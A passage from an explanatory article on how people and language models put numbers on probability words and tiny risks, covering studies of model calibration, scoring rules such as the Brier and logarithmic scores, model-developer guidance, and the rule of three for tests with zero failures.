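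The comparison cut the error from at least twentyfold to less than half. It also raised the estimate, whereas the examples in the tournament survey came before a huge fall. But this was one person and one question, and it worked because Rodriguez could reason about how stings and lightning compare. The records could then show how accurate the new estimate was. People can also compare human extinction with lightning, but humanity has no past extinctions that would show whether the comparison improved their answer. Karger acknowledges this difference and suggests approaching it in stages, for instance by asking for the chance of death by lightning fifty years from now, when past rates will be less reliable.

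Comparing a risk to a familiar one can also mislead when the two cover different periods. The 1-in-300,000 figure for lightning covers a whole lifetime. If a company's AI system had the same chance of causing a disaster each year, the risk over 80 years would be about 1 in 3,750, so calling it "as unlikely as being killed by lightning" would be falsely reassuring. The comparison also leaves out severity, since lightning rarely kills more than a few people at once.

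### Below 1 in 10,000

The smallest chance known to appear in the experiments above that compared numerical formats was 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. Participants in the study of European side-effect terms saw a chance of 1 in 20,000, but they only had to choose a word for it. The tournament survey covered far smaller chances and used odds together with familiar risks. It shows that people will write chances such as 1 in 30 million, but not that they understand them. None of these studies tested fixed denominators or percentages with many decimals for chances below 1 in 10,000.

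Researchers can test how well people understand tiny chances by asking about events with good records, such as deaths from lightning or falling fridges. In 2024, Karger described one such experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, in which some ways of asking produced more accurate forecasts than others. The experiment had only a few hundred participants at that point, and Karger did not yet know whether the result would hold.

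Forecasters may also need practice. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), a plan for forecasting tournaments, recommends training people in simulated worlds to judge chances below 1%. It also recommends scoring rules that reward fine distinctions between such chances. The Brier score, a common rule, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. When an event doesn't happen, the penalty is 0.0001 points for a forecast of 1% and practically zero for a forecast of one in a million. The penalties for forecasts of 30% and 40% differ by 0.07 points, or 700 times as much. The Brier score therefore gives forecasters little reason to work out whether a remote chance is 1% or far smaller.

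The institute also wants to know whether good forecasters can tell 0.001% from 0.000001%. It reports that if they can't, some advocates of the precautionary principle, which favours caution when a danger is uncertain, would treat a catastrophe with a stated chance of 0.000001% as if the chance were 0.001%, or 1,000 times higher. Pinsent objects that forecasters probably overstate such chances more often than they understate them. People rarely think about chances as small as 0.000001%, so they are more likely to write 0.001% when they mean something much smaller than to write 0.000001% when they mean 0.001%.

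## What numbers do language models attach to probability words?

When researchers ask language models to put a percentage on a word such as "unlikely", the larger models usually answer fairly close to the human average. But researchers have hardly tested how models handle very small chances. European drug leaflets use "rare" for chances of at most 0.1%, yet four popular chatbots gave the word an average of 4.2%.

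A model that helps people write has to interpret probability words and choose which ones to use. In *When "Probably" Isn't Enough*, an article for the University of Southern California, Ballon imagines a doctor who notes that serious side effects of a vaccine are "unlikely", meaning 1 or 2%. An AI assistant turns the note into an email that warns of "a meaningful risk", and the patient considers skipping the vaccine. The model could make the error when interpreting "unlikely" or when choosing a phrase to replace it.

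### Nineteen models and eleven expressions

In the broadest recent test, Petridis and colleagues gave 19 models eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". The models ranged from large commercial systems, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, to small ones that anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama 3 8B. For each expression, the model had to give the event's probability as a whole number from 0 to 100. The prompt defined 0 as definitely not happening, 50 as a coin flip and 100 as definitely happening, because some models had reversed the scale in early trials. The researchers asked about each expression ten times.

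On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as the people in Mosteller and Youtz's review. They also put "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" almost exactly where people put them. These three matches are weak evidence that models understand the words as people do, because the prompt defined 0, 50 and 100 in nearly the same terms. The order of the other eight expressions is more informative, because nothing in the prompt indicated that order.

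The largest gap between models and people was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. The numbers also varied most between models for this word. The human average depends on the source. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a survey of how models express doubt, gives a human average of 42%, with a range from 17% to 89%.

*Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities* (Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker, 2025) found the opposite gap using simulated patient questions. The four chatbots tested averaged 30% for "possible", compared with 43% for people. Grok 2.0 averaged 14% and Gemini 2.0 averaged 56%. Models do not seem to give "possible" a consistently higher or lower probability than people do.

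Petridis and colleagues also ran a version in which the models had to justify each number in three or four sentences. Most models' answers became more consistent, but the differences between models grew. A few explanations contained serious errors. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, once gave "impossible" a 90% chance after reversing the scale, and gpt-oss-20b gave "almost certain" 1% because it had estimated how often the text of the prompt would occur in ordinary writing. Asking a model to explain its number may therefore produce a more consistent answer that is no closer to ordinary usage.

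### Do models overrate negative words?

Petridis and colleagues found good evidence that the language models they tested attach higher numbers than people do to both negative words, such as "unlikely" and "improbable", and positive words, such as "likely" and "probable". They found only weak evidence that the excess is larger for negative words, although their abstract reports "a systematic upward bias for negative expressions". The excess was about 2.1 percentage points larger for negative words, and a difference at least that large would turn up about one time in twenty even if models treated both kinds of word alike (p = 0.05). The median difference was 0.9 points, and the difference was not statistically significant when models explained their answers. The researchers call it "suggestive rather than established".

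The upward shift also affects pairs of opposites. The researchers measured this by adding the averages for the two words and subtracting 100. If "likely" averaged 80% and "unlikely" 20%, the result would be zero.

| Pair | Gap for models | Gap for people |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible / certain | −0.1 | −2 |
| Very unlikely / very likely | −4.3 | −7 |
| Improbable / probable | −8.8 | −16 |
| Unlikely / likely | −4.3 | −15 |

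People's averages for "unlikely" and "likely" add up to 85%, while the models' add up to nearly 96%, so the models' averages are closer to symmetric around 50%. Together, the gaps and the 2.1-point difference imply that the models' averages were roughly 5 points above people's for the negative words and 3 points above for the positive ones.

A bias of five percentage points is small compared with how widely people disagree about "unlikely", but Petridis and colleagues warn that it could falsely reassure patients. A model might use "unlikely" for a side effect with a 23% chance, and the patient might take the word to mean 18%. The bias could also cause a slight false alarm if a doctor writes "unlikely" to mean 18% and the model tells the patient 23%.

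The shift may not hold for other models or questions. In the medical test by Jackson and colleagues, chatbots averaged 19% for "unlikely" and 69% for "likely", close to people's averages of 18% and 72%. The human figures that Petridis and colleagues used date from 1990 or earlier, so people's usage may have changed since.

Older models differed from people too. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) compared several models with 123 survey participants on 17 phrases. GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 phrases, and the more advanced GPT-4 on 12. GPT-4 matched people on "almost certain" and "about even", but its median for "likely" was 15 points from theirs. Ballon puts GPT-4's reading of "likely" at about four-fifths and people's at about two-thirds.

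The study later appeared in the journal *npj Complexity*, and one of the researchers wrote about it for Fortune in February 2026. In the published version, Ballon reports significant differences on 13 of the 17 phrases. That version still covers GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models of that generation, so it is not a replication on newer systems.

### From a number to a word and back

A model can give sensible numbers for words and still choose the wrong words for numbers. Petridis and colleagues tested both directions together. They drew 30 whole numbers between 0 and 100 at random and asked each model for a word or short phrase for each. In a separate query, they asked the model to turn its phrase back into a number. If a model turned 70 into "likely" and "likely" into 75, the error was 5 points. They repeated this five times for each number, for 150 trials per model.

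Some error is unavoidable if a model uses only a few different numbers. Suppose it uses *k* numbers, each in the middle of an equal part of the scale. Each part is then 100/*k* points wide, and on average the original number lies a quarter of that width from the middle. The smallest possible average error is therefore 25/*k* points, or about 1.7 points for a model that uses 15 numbers.

The researchers also needed a comparison for poor scores. Two random numbers between 0 and 100 differ by 33 points on average, but a model that answered 50 every time would have an average error of only 25. A model with a larger average error would have been more accurate if it had ignored the question and always answered 50. The table shows eight of the 19 models.

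| Model | Different numbers returned | Smallest possible average error | Actual average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15 | 1.7 | 6.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.3 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.5 | 26.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 3.1 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 2.1 | 27.7 |

Fifteen of the 19 models had an average error below 25 points. The exceptions were Qwen 14B and the last three models in the table. Larger models seem to do better. GPT-5 had an average error of 4.6 points, compared with 9.0 for GPT-5.4 mini and 26.8 for GPT-5.4 nano. But each family included only a few models, and they may differ in training as well as size.

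A model can score worse than 25 without answering at random. The researchers shuffled each model's answers among the questions 5,000 times and counted how often the shuffled answers did at least as well as the real ones. For Mistral 7B, this happened in 10% of shuffles, so its answers had no detectable connection to the original numbers. Llama 3 8B was borderline. The answers of Qwen 14B and GPT-5.4 nano were clearly connected to the questions, but a model can be partly right and still score badly if it sometimes reverses the scale. Reversing the scale can produce an error of nearly 100 points, while an answer of 50 is never wrong by more than 50. The paper's discussion describes "a small subset" of models as indistinguishable from chance, but only Mistral 7B clearly fits that description.

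The models made their errors at different steps. Gemma 4 8B often used about three different phrases in five attempts at the same number, but its second step recovered enough of the meaning to beat 25 points. GPT-5.4 nano chose its phrases fairly consistently and then gave the wrong numbers for them.

Tang and colleagues used a different test of how a model chooses probability words based on evidence. They gave GPT-4 a list of 20 measurements, such as the heights of specimens, and asked it to complete a sentence about the next one. In one example, 12 of the 20 heights were below 99, and the model had to say whether the next specimen was "almost certainly", "likely to be", "maybe", "unlikely to be" or "almost certainly not" below 99.

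GPT-4 did better than chance on all four of the researchers' measures of consistency, but one of its best scores was misleading. That score measured whether the model avoided switching to a weaker word as the event became more probable. GPT-4 scored almost perfectly because it often chose the same word regardless of the event's probability. When the researchers also required the word to fit the data, its score fell steeply.

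The round-trip test has a similar weakness, because it measures only whether a model is consistent. A model that always described 70% as "doubtful" and always read "doubtful" as 70% would get a perfect score but mislead readers. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* uses a different method, giving each word the number that best predicts how often a model is right when it uses that word. That number measures how much to trust an answer, and it can differ from the number the model gives when asked what the word means.

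### Effects of context

A model's answer can depend on whether the statement containing the word is true. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, showed ten models sentences in which a named person calls something "likely", "unlikely" and so on, and asked how probable that person thought it was. The first sentences concerned things nobody could check, such as whether someone's boss had two pets. On these, seven of the ten models agreed with the answers of 94 people better than those people typically agreed with one another. This comparison favoured the models, because their answers clustered around the most popular numbers while people's were more spread out.

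The researchers then used general-knowledge statements, half of them true and half false. Whether a statement was true should not have affected the answer, since the question was still what the speaker thought. But the six models that had agreed best with people gave numbers 7 points lower on average when the statement was false. For "possible", the difference was almost 50 points. People's answers shifted much less. Nearly every model showed the same pattern in a further test with 400 science statements.

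The bias also affected ordinary writing. Belem and colleagues asked ChatGPT for headlines about two imaginary studies, each of which had found something "probable". ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" that humans are to blame for climate change, but that a study "suggests" a "possible link" between early vaccination and autism. The second headline understates how confident the imaginary scientists were, although caution about vaccines and autism may be good journalism. A model might make a similar change when summarising a company's statement that an AI catastrophe is "very unlikely", depending on what its training data contains about such catastrophes, but the researchers did not test this.

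The subject of a question can even reverse how GPT-4 interprets a phrase. In *A comparison of human and GPT-4 use of probabilistic phrases*, Maloney, Dal Martello and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 what probability a doctor would mean by a "low risk" of a headache, and it answered 10%. When they asked what a financial adviser would mean by "low risk" if the question was whether an investment would rise in value, it answered 85%, explaining that a low-risk investment is likely to do well. That is a reasonable reading of an awkward question, but people gave a much lower number. If a company writes only "low risk", a model has to infer which outcome the phrase refers to.

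One strange answer does not show that a model consistently answers that way, though. GPT-4 also put "not certain" at 95% in the medical setting, but did not do so again when the researchers ran that part four more times. Across all 23 phrases, its estimates agreed with those of the 50 participants at least as well as the participants' estimates agreed with one another.

Jackson and colleagues also varied how serious the illness was and whether the patient sounded anxious. These changes significantly affected the number for 33 of the 40 combinations of chatbot and word. When the researchers didn't insist on a number, ChatGPT-4o gave none in 94% of its answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave none in 31%. The odds of getting no number were about three times as high for serious illnesses and more than four times as high for anxious questions. These models were from early 2025, and newer ones may behave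 differently.

### Chances below 1%

"Rare" is the best available test of how chatbots interpret a word with an official meaning below 1%. In the study by Jackson and colleagues, the four chatbots' average values for "rare" ranged from 1.6% for Grok 2.0 to 6.0% for Gemini 2.0. The overall average of 4.2% is 42 times the European guidelines' upper limit of 0.1%. A patient who asked one of these chatbots to explain a leaflet could easily be falsely alarmed.

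Jackson and colleagues conclude that chatbots interpret such words more as the public does than as the guidelines define them. For "rare", this is true when the figures are compared by ratio, since the public's average of 10% is only about 2.4 times the chatbots' figure. In percentage points, the chatbots' figure is slightly closer to the guidelines.

The other studies are even less informative about tiny chances. The response floor was 5% for Belem and colleagues and for Maloney and colleagues, and 1% for Petridis and colleagues. Tang and colleagues' English prompts allowed smaller answers by asking for a decimal between 0 and 1, but the lowest phrases on their list were ones like "almost no chance", which people usually put at 1% or more. For one comparison, they sorted the answers into bands 5 points wide, which put 4% and one in a billion in the same band.

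The round-trip test was also unlikely to reveal a problem with small chances. Its random sample contained 26 different whole-number percentages, so there is about a three-in-four chance that it did not include 1%. The prompt also gave "likely", "almost certain" and "unlikely" as example phrases, which may have discouraged models from using more extreme ones.

Even with smaller numbers, scoring in percentage points would have hidden the mistakes that matter. If a model turned 0.1% into "very unlikely" and then into 5%, the chance would have grown fiftyfold, but the error would be only 4.9 points, about the same as the best models' average errors. Ballon reports that models and people agree closely on phrases at the extremes, such as "almost no chance", but a small difference in percentage points can be a large ratio there too.

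### A round-trip test for tiny chances

A better test would measure errors as ratios. It could use nine probabilities, each a tenth of the one before, from 1 in 10 to 1 in a billion. The tester would give a model one of these and ask for a short phrase that expresses it without numbers. Expressions such as "one in a million" would also be banned, because they would let the model copy the answer. In a new conversation, the tester would show the model only the phrase and ask it to fill in X in "1 in X". Fifty attempts at each probability would make 450 trials per model.

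The error in each trial is the number of orders of magnitude between the two chances:

error = log₁₀(recovered chance ÷ original chance)

An error of 0 means the model recovered the original chance exactly. An error of +1 means the recovered chance is ten times the original, which would cause a false alarm. An error of −1 means it is a tenth of the original, which would cause false reassurance.

Suppose the starting chance of an injury is 1 in 1,000,000. The model describes it as "extremely unlikely", then converts that phrase to 1 in 1,000 in the new conversation. The recovered chance is 1,000 times too large, so the error is +3. In percentage points, the chance has gone from 0.0001% to 0.1%, an error of just under 0.1 points. That is about 45 times smaller than the average error of GPT-5.5, the best model in the test by Petridis and colleagues. The trial would count as almost perfect under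 their scoring, even though the expected number of injuries among a million people has risen from 1 to 1,000.

The same baselines apply to this scale. A model that ignored the question would do best by always answering 1 in 100,000, the middle of the nine chances. Its average absolute error would be about 2.2 orders of magnitude. At best, a model with only three phrases could reduce that error to about 0.67, by using each phrase for three neighbouring chances and always returning the middle one. A larger error from such a model would show that it was using its phrases inconsistently or dividing the scale badly.

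A model should fail at a given starting chance if more than five of the 50 attempts produce a number over ten times too large or too small. Most side-effect terms in European drug leaflets cover a tenfold range, so a model with larger errors could not choose among them reliably. An answer of zero should also count as a failure, because it turns a small chance into an impossibility. A model that used the same phrase for 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a billion would fail for at least one of them, since no single number is within a factor of ten of both.

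The tester should report results for each starting chance separately, because a model could do well down to 1 in 1,000 and then use "extremely unlikely" for everything smaller. The answers for "rare" suggest that models would mostly give chances that are too large. But asking for "1 in X" may itself lead to smaller answers, as it seems to have done in the survey on human extinction, so the tester should repeat the experiment with percentages.

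The tester should also ask the model to convert each chance from odds to a percentage and back. If it makes mistakes there, the problem is at least partly its arithmetic. Finally, people should read the model's phrases and write down the numbers they think the phrases mean, because a model might always use "remote" for one in a million and correctly convert it back, while human readers take the word to mean 5%. If people and models both turned "extremely unlikely" into 1 in 1,000, the problem would be the phrase, and a model that was better at using it would not help.

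No published study appears to have run such a test. Researchers have measured chances this small in language models for other purposes. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), for example, deals with how often models produce particular rare outputs, some with a chance of about one in a billion. But a model can have a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a word without being able to describe that chance to a reader.

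## Does a model's wording match how likely the event is?

Often it doesn't. Language models tend to state more confidence in their answers than their accuracy justifies, and people trust those answers more when they come with a long explanation. Further training can correct much of this overconfidence on ordinary questions. It is less likely to correct a forecast of 1% for an event with a 1-in-100,000 chance, because the usual scoring methods barely penalise that error.

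### Three numbers that can disagree

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether a drug will damage their liver, and the drug does this to 1 in 10,000 people who take it. As the model answers, it calculates a probability for every possible next word, and it might give "yes" a probability of 0.5%, which is 50 times the true chance. It then writes that liver damage is "unlikely", which the patient takes to mean 18%, or 1,800 times the true chance.

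*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) treats the true probability of a future event as unobservable, since researchers see only whether the event happens. It notes that forecasting studies typically use the forecast a model writes, such as "I estimate a 20% chance". That figure may differ from the one implied by the model's internal probabilities. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) stresses that the two are different measurements.

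Converting the probabilities of words into the probability of an event is also difficult. The model could answer the patient with "no", "that won't happen" or "ask your doctor", and a researcher has to decide which answers mean the same thing before adding up their probabilities. For a rare event, answers that mean neither yes nor no can have a higher total probability than answers that mean yes. If the model gives a 1% probability to answers like "ask your doctor", that is 100 times the true chance of liver damage.

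Most of the research concerns a model's confidence that its answer is right, but the results also bear on small probabilities. Being "95% confident" that a drug won't harm a patient's liver implies a 5% chance that the drug will.

### Stated confidence and accuracy

Earlier research found that models' internal probabilities predicted whether their answers were right better than the confidence they stated when asked. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025) tested whether fine-tuning (training an existing model further on chosen examples) could improve this stated confidence. The study used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Before fine-tuning, both models were overconfident, and their stated confidence clustered around values such as 85%, 90% and 95%.

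The researchers measured calibration by grouping answers with similar stated confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with the share of answers that were right. The calibration error is the average gap, with larger groups counting for more. If a model states 90% confidence in each of 100 answers and gets 60 right, the error is 30 percentage points.

To create the training examples, the researchers asked a model each question several times and recorded how often it gave its most common answer. They then looked up how often the model was right at that level of agreement. For example, if it gave the same answer in 8 of 10 attempts, and such answers were right 70% of the time, they trained it to state 70%.

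After training, GPT-4.1 mini's calibration error on school maths problems fell from 75 points to 4. The chance that it gave a correct answer higher confidence than a wrong one rose from 53%, barely better than guessing, to 76%. Its accuracy hardly changed, so the improvement came from better confidence estimates.

The gains were smaller on medical and legal questions, which the training had not covered. Learning to state better percentages also didn't reliably help a model choose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. Training on both tasks together worked better.

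It would be hard to teach a model to state very small chances with this method. Asking a question 100 times will rarely reveal an answer that the model gives once in 100,000 attempts. Even millions of attempts would show how often the model changes its answer, which may have little to do with how often the drug damages a liver. The researchers also add a little random noise to the training figures so that the model doesn't memorise a few values. Noise of a tenth of a percentage point would be 100 times as large as a 1-in-100,000 chance.

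### How readers judge a model's answers

A well-calibrated model can still mislead people if its wording doesn't convey its confidence. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compared models' internal confidence with the confidence of 301 people who read the models' answers. The participants saw a question and the model's answer, usually with an explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right without seeing the model's internal confidence.

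In the first experiment, people read the models' normal explanations. The table shows how often a correct answer received higher confidence than a wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Type of question | Model's internal confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | Trivia | 78% | 59% |

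The models' internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but little of it reached the readers. On the multiple-choice questions, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, so they had little besides the explanation to judge an answer by.

In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. Readers' confidence was highest when the model wrote that it was "sure", lower when it wrote "somewhat sure", and lowest when it wrote "not sure". Longer explanations also raised readers' confidence. For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a short one had 34, while the briefest responses stated only the answer and how sure the model was.

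The longer explanations didn't help people spot mistakes. People gave a correct answer a higher confidence rating than a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A chatbot that writes a page on why a side effect is unlikely may therefore reassure a patient more than one that writes a sentence, even if the page contains no better evidence. The experiment didn't test this for rare events.

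Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording always matched the model's internal confidence. They kept only the responses in which it did, such as those where a model with low confidence had written "I am not sure". Readers were then better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This was a reanalysis of existing responses, not a test of a chatbot that adjusted its wording to its confidence. People's own answers to the multiple-choice questions also didn't become more accurate, probably because they rarely knew a better answer than the model's.

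The models in these experiments are now old, and newer ones may explain their answers differently. Three levels of confidence also suit a quiz much better than a safety warning. A model limited to "sure", "somewhat sure" and "not sure" would have to use "sure" for both a drug that is safe for 99% of patients and one that is safe for 99.999%, although the first harms 1,000 times as many people.

### Training a model on readers' forecasts

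Another approach is to have a reader use the model's answer to forecast whether something is true or will happen, and to give the model a higher reward for a better forecast. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) cites LACIE, or "listener-aware finetuning", as an early example of training with the audience in mind.

This method should in principle discourage a word such as "rare" whenever it leads readers to overestimate a risk, even if the word fits an official definition. But training needs many forecasts, so developers would probably use a second model as the reader. Chatbots put a lower number on "rare" than people do, so a model trained this way would learn to write for chatbots. Its reward would also depend on how the developers score the forecasts, which is a serious problem when the chances are tiny.

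### Models' forecasts of rare events

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, gave four models from 2024 100 questions about near-future events, such as whether the social network X would declare bankruptcy in 2024 and whether a French weather station would be warmer a week later. When simply asked for a percentage, the models gave forecasts that averaged 45% and were typically only 13 points away from 50%.

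That caution is reasonable for a question about next week's temperature, but it would lead to a gross overestimate of the chance of a rare disaster. The four models' average Brier scores ranged from 0.208 to 0.227, where lower is better and always answering 50% would score 0.25. These averages provide almost no information about calibration below 5%, because they mostly reflect errors on ordinary questions.

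The researchers also tried 37 other prompts. One was meant to counter a bias towards round numbers and another mentioned a scoring rule, but neither improved the forecasts. Two prompts made the forecasts clearly worse. One encouraged the models to reason in Bayesian terms, and the other had them propose and evaluate several answers. These two prompts also produced the forecasts furthest from 50%, so pushing a model towards more extreme probabilities can make it less accurate.

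Current models may well do better, but testing their forecasts below 5% takes a lot of data. If a model forecasts 1% for each of 100 unrelated events, there is a 37% chance that none of them happens when the true probabilities are 1%, and a 99.9% chance when they are 1 in 100,000. Seeing none happen is consistent with both a well-calibrated model and one whose forecasts are 1,000 times too high.

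A tester would also need to check whether a model tends to give round numbers. The clusters at 85%, 90% and 95% in the fine-tuning study suggest that some models tend to answer in multiples of five. If a model did the same at the bottom of the scale, its smallest non-zero forecast would be 5%. This is a guess based on models' confidence in quiz answers, but testers could check it by counting how often a model writes exactly 1% or 5% for events whose known chances differ widely.

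Public benchmarks can reward a forecast that is too high. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) draws some of its questions from prediction markets. Until such a question is settled, the benchmark compares a model's forecast with the crowd's. If the crowd puts a 1-in-100,000 event at 1%, a model gets the best provisional score by also answering 1%. The benchmark replaces that score once the outcome is known, but a question about a remote catastrophe could stay open for years.

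### What scoring rules penalise

The Brier score is "strictly proper", which means forecasters get the best average score by stating the chance they believe. For a rare event, though, stating a much larger chance worsens their average score only slightly.

Suppose an event has a 1-in-100,000 chance and a model forecasts 1%. The squared-error penalty is 0.01², or 0.0001, if the event doesn't happen, and 0.99², or about 0.98, if it does. Because the event is so rare, the average penalty is about 0.00011, compared with 0.00001 for a forecast of the correct chance. Overstating the chance by a factor of 1,000 therefore adds only about 0.0001 to the average penalty.

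In general, the average cost of a wrong forecast under the Brier score is:

extra penalty = (stated chance − true chance)²

Only the difference in percentage points matters, so forecasting 1% for an event with a 0.001% chance carries about the same penalty as forecasting 51% for the toss of a fair coin.

The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. Its penalty is −ln(*q*), where *q* is the chance the forecaster gave to what happened. The table shows how much higher the average penalty is for various forecasts of the 1-in-100,000 event than for the correct forecast.

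| Stated chance | Extra Brier penalty | Extra logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 0.0009 |
| 0 | 0.0000000001 | Infinite |

Under the logarithmic score, the 1% forecast is about as bad as a 57% forecast that a fair coin lands heads. That penalty is larger than under the Brier score, but still small for overstating a risk by a factor of 1,000. If ten of a benchmark's 1,000 questions concerned such events, the error would raise the average Brier score by 0.000001 and the average logarithmic score by 0.0001. The best and worst of the four models in the forecasting study differed by 0.019 in Brier score, which is 19,000 times the increase from this error.

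The logarithmic score penalizes false reassurance more than false alarm. If the true chance is 1% and a model states 1 in 100,000, the average extra penalty is 0.06, about six times the penalty for stating 1% when the true chance is 1 in 100,000. The Brier score penalizes the two mistakes equally. A forecast of zero has an infinite average penalty under the logarithmic score, because the event will occasionally happen, but almost no penalty under the Brier score.

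Calibration error can also miss large relative errors in forecasts of rare events. A model that forecast 1% for thousands of events with a 1-in-100,000 chance would have a calibration error of about one percentage point. That is well below the 4 points that GPT-4.1 mini reached after training, even though every forecast would be 1,000 times too high.

If the true chance is known, researchers can measure a forecast's error in orders of magnitude, as in the round-trip test proposed earlier. The 1% forecast would then be off by three orders of magnitude, and the 51% forecast for a coin by less than a hundredth of one. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which deals with how often models produce rare outputs, points out that earlier measures of this kind are undefined when the estimate is zero, and that underestimates and overestimates do different kinds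 of harm. Developers could use such a measure to train models on lotteries and well-studied side effects, but they couldn't apply it directly to an AI catastrophe because nobody knows its true chance.

### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told models to express uncertainty whenever it would or should affect what the user does, and to be more explicit when the stakes are high. By default, they should use conversational phrases such as "I think" or "It might be" and avoid percentages unless a user or developer asked for them. The section on uncertainty had no advice on very small chances.

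Those phrases work for a doubtful answer to a trivia question. But telling a patient that a drug "might" cause liver damage could alarm them when the chance is 1 in 10,000, and none of the section's example phrases suits a risk that small. The advice against percentages covered the model's own uncertainty, so a model could still quote a known rate for a side effect. If it was unsure of the figure, it was supposed to use round numbers and words such as "about", as in "about 1 in 10,000". A model that confused its own uncertainty with a known rate might give the patient a vague word when it knew the number.

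The same section ranked a confident right answer above a hedged right one, with a confident wrong answer last. This ranking makes sense for questions of fact, but it is risky for rare dangers. If a drug damages the liver of one user in 10,000 and a user asks whether it will damage theirs, a flat "no" will almost always be right and so will usually outrank "almost certainly not". The instruction to consider the stakes favors the hedged answer, but a model would have to decide for itself how to weigh that instruction against the ranking.

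OpenAI has revised the Spec since then, most recently on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the latest version is organised around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI dropped much of its detailed style guidance, and that honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. That principle is sound, but it doesn't settle whether a model should write "very unlikely" or "1 in 100,000".

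*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. Good character may lead a model to try not to mislead a patient, but the model must also take into account that people read "rare" as about 10%.

Developers could test whether their models' wording matches how likely an event is. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests that OpenAI uses to measure how well its models follow the Model Spec. A useful addition would be to tell a model that a side effect has a rate of 1 in 10,000 and ask it to explain the risk to a patient. People who read the explanation would then estimate how many patients out of a million would be harmed, and their estimates could be compared with the correct answer, 100.

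## How small a probability can the evidence support?

If a developer tests a model 3,000 times and sees no dangerous failure, the results support saying that the chance of one is below about 1 in 1,000 per use. Supporting a claim of less than 1 in a million would take about three million tests without such a failure, under conditions that AI tests rarely meet. A developer can also argue for a smaller number from how the system works. But the argument may be wrong, and when the number is tiny, the chance of such an error can matter more than the number.

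### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same chance *p* of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent, so one result doesn't affect the next. The chance of getting through one trial without a failure is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The higher *p* is, the luckier a clean run would be. To find the highest plausible *p*, statisticians usually look for the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

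(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

p ≈ 3/n

If an event has not occurred in n trials, the 95% upper bound on its probability is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule for more than 30 trials, though even with 20 it gives 15% when the exact answer is 14%. The paper was written for surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths in their new keyhole operations. In published series of such operations where no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel, the upper bounds on the risk of these outcomes ranged from 0.4% to 12%. A bound of 12% corresponds to only about 25 patients, far too few to show that an operation is safe.

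| Claimed chance | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| Below 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| Below 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

"Below 1 in 1,000" is an upper bound, not a best guess. Readers who take it to mean "about 1 in 1,000" may be falsely alarmed, since a system that never fails would also pass 3,000 tests. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that these bounds also become too cautious when combined. Suppose a disaster requires two independent safeguards to fail, and each has passed 3,000 tests. Multiplying the two bounds gives 1 in a million. But if each safeguard failed once in 1,000 uses, the chance of both passing all their tests would be only 0.25%, so the combined bound is much more cautious than a 95% bound.

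Some statisticians prefer to start from what people already know. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative", and that analysts should state their prior information openly and combine it with the test results. This works well for a new car's brakes, because engineers have decades of records on similar brakes. It is harder to do for an AI catastrophe, where people disagree most about what to believe before the tests.

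### Why AI tests rarely meet the conditions

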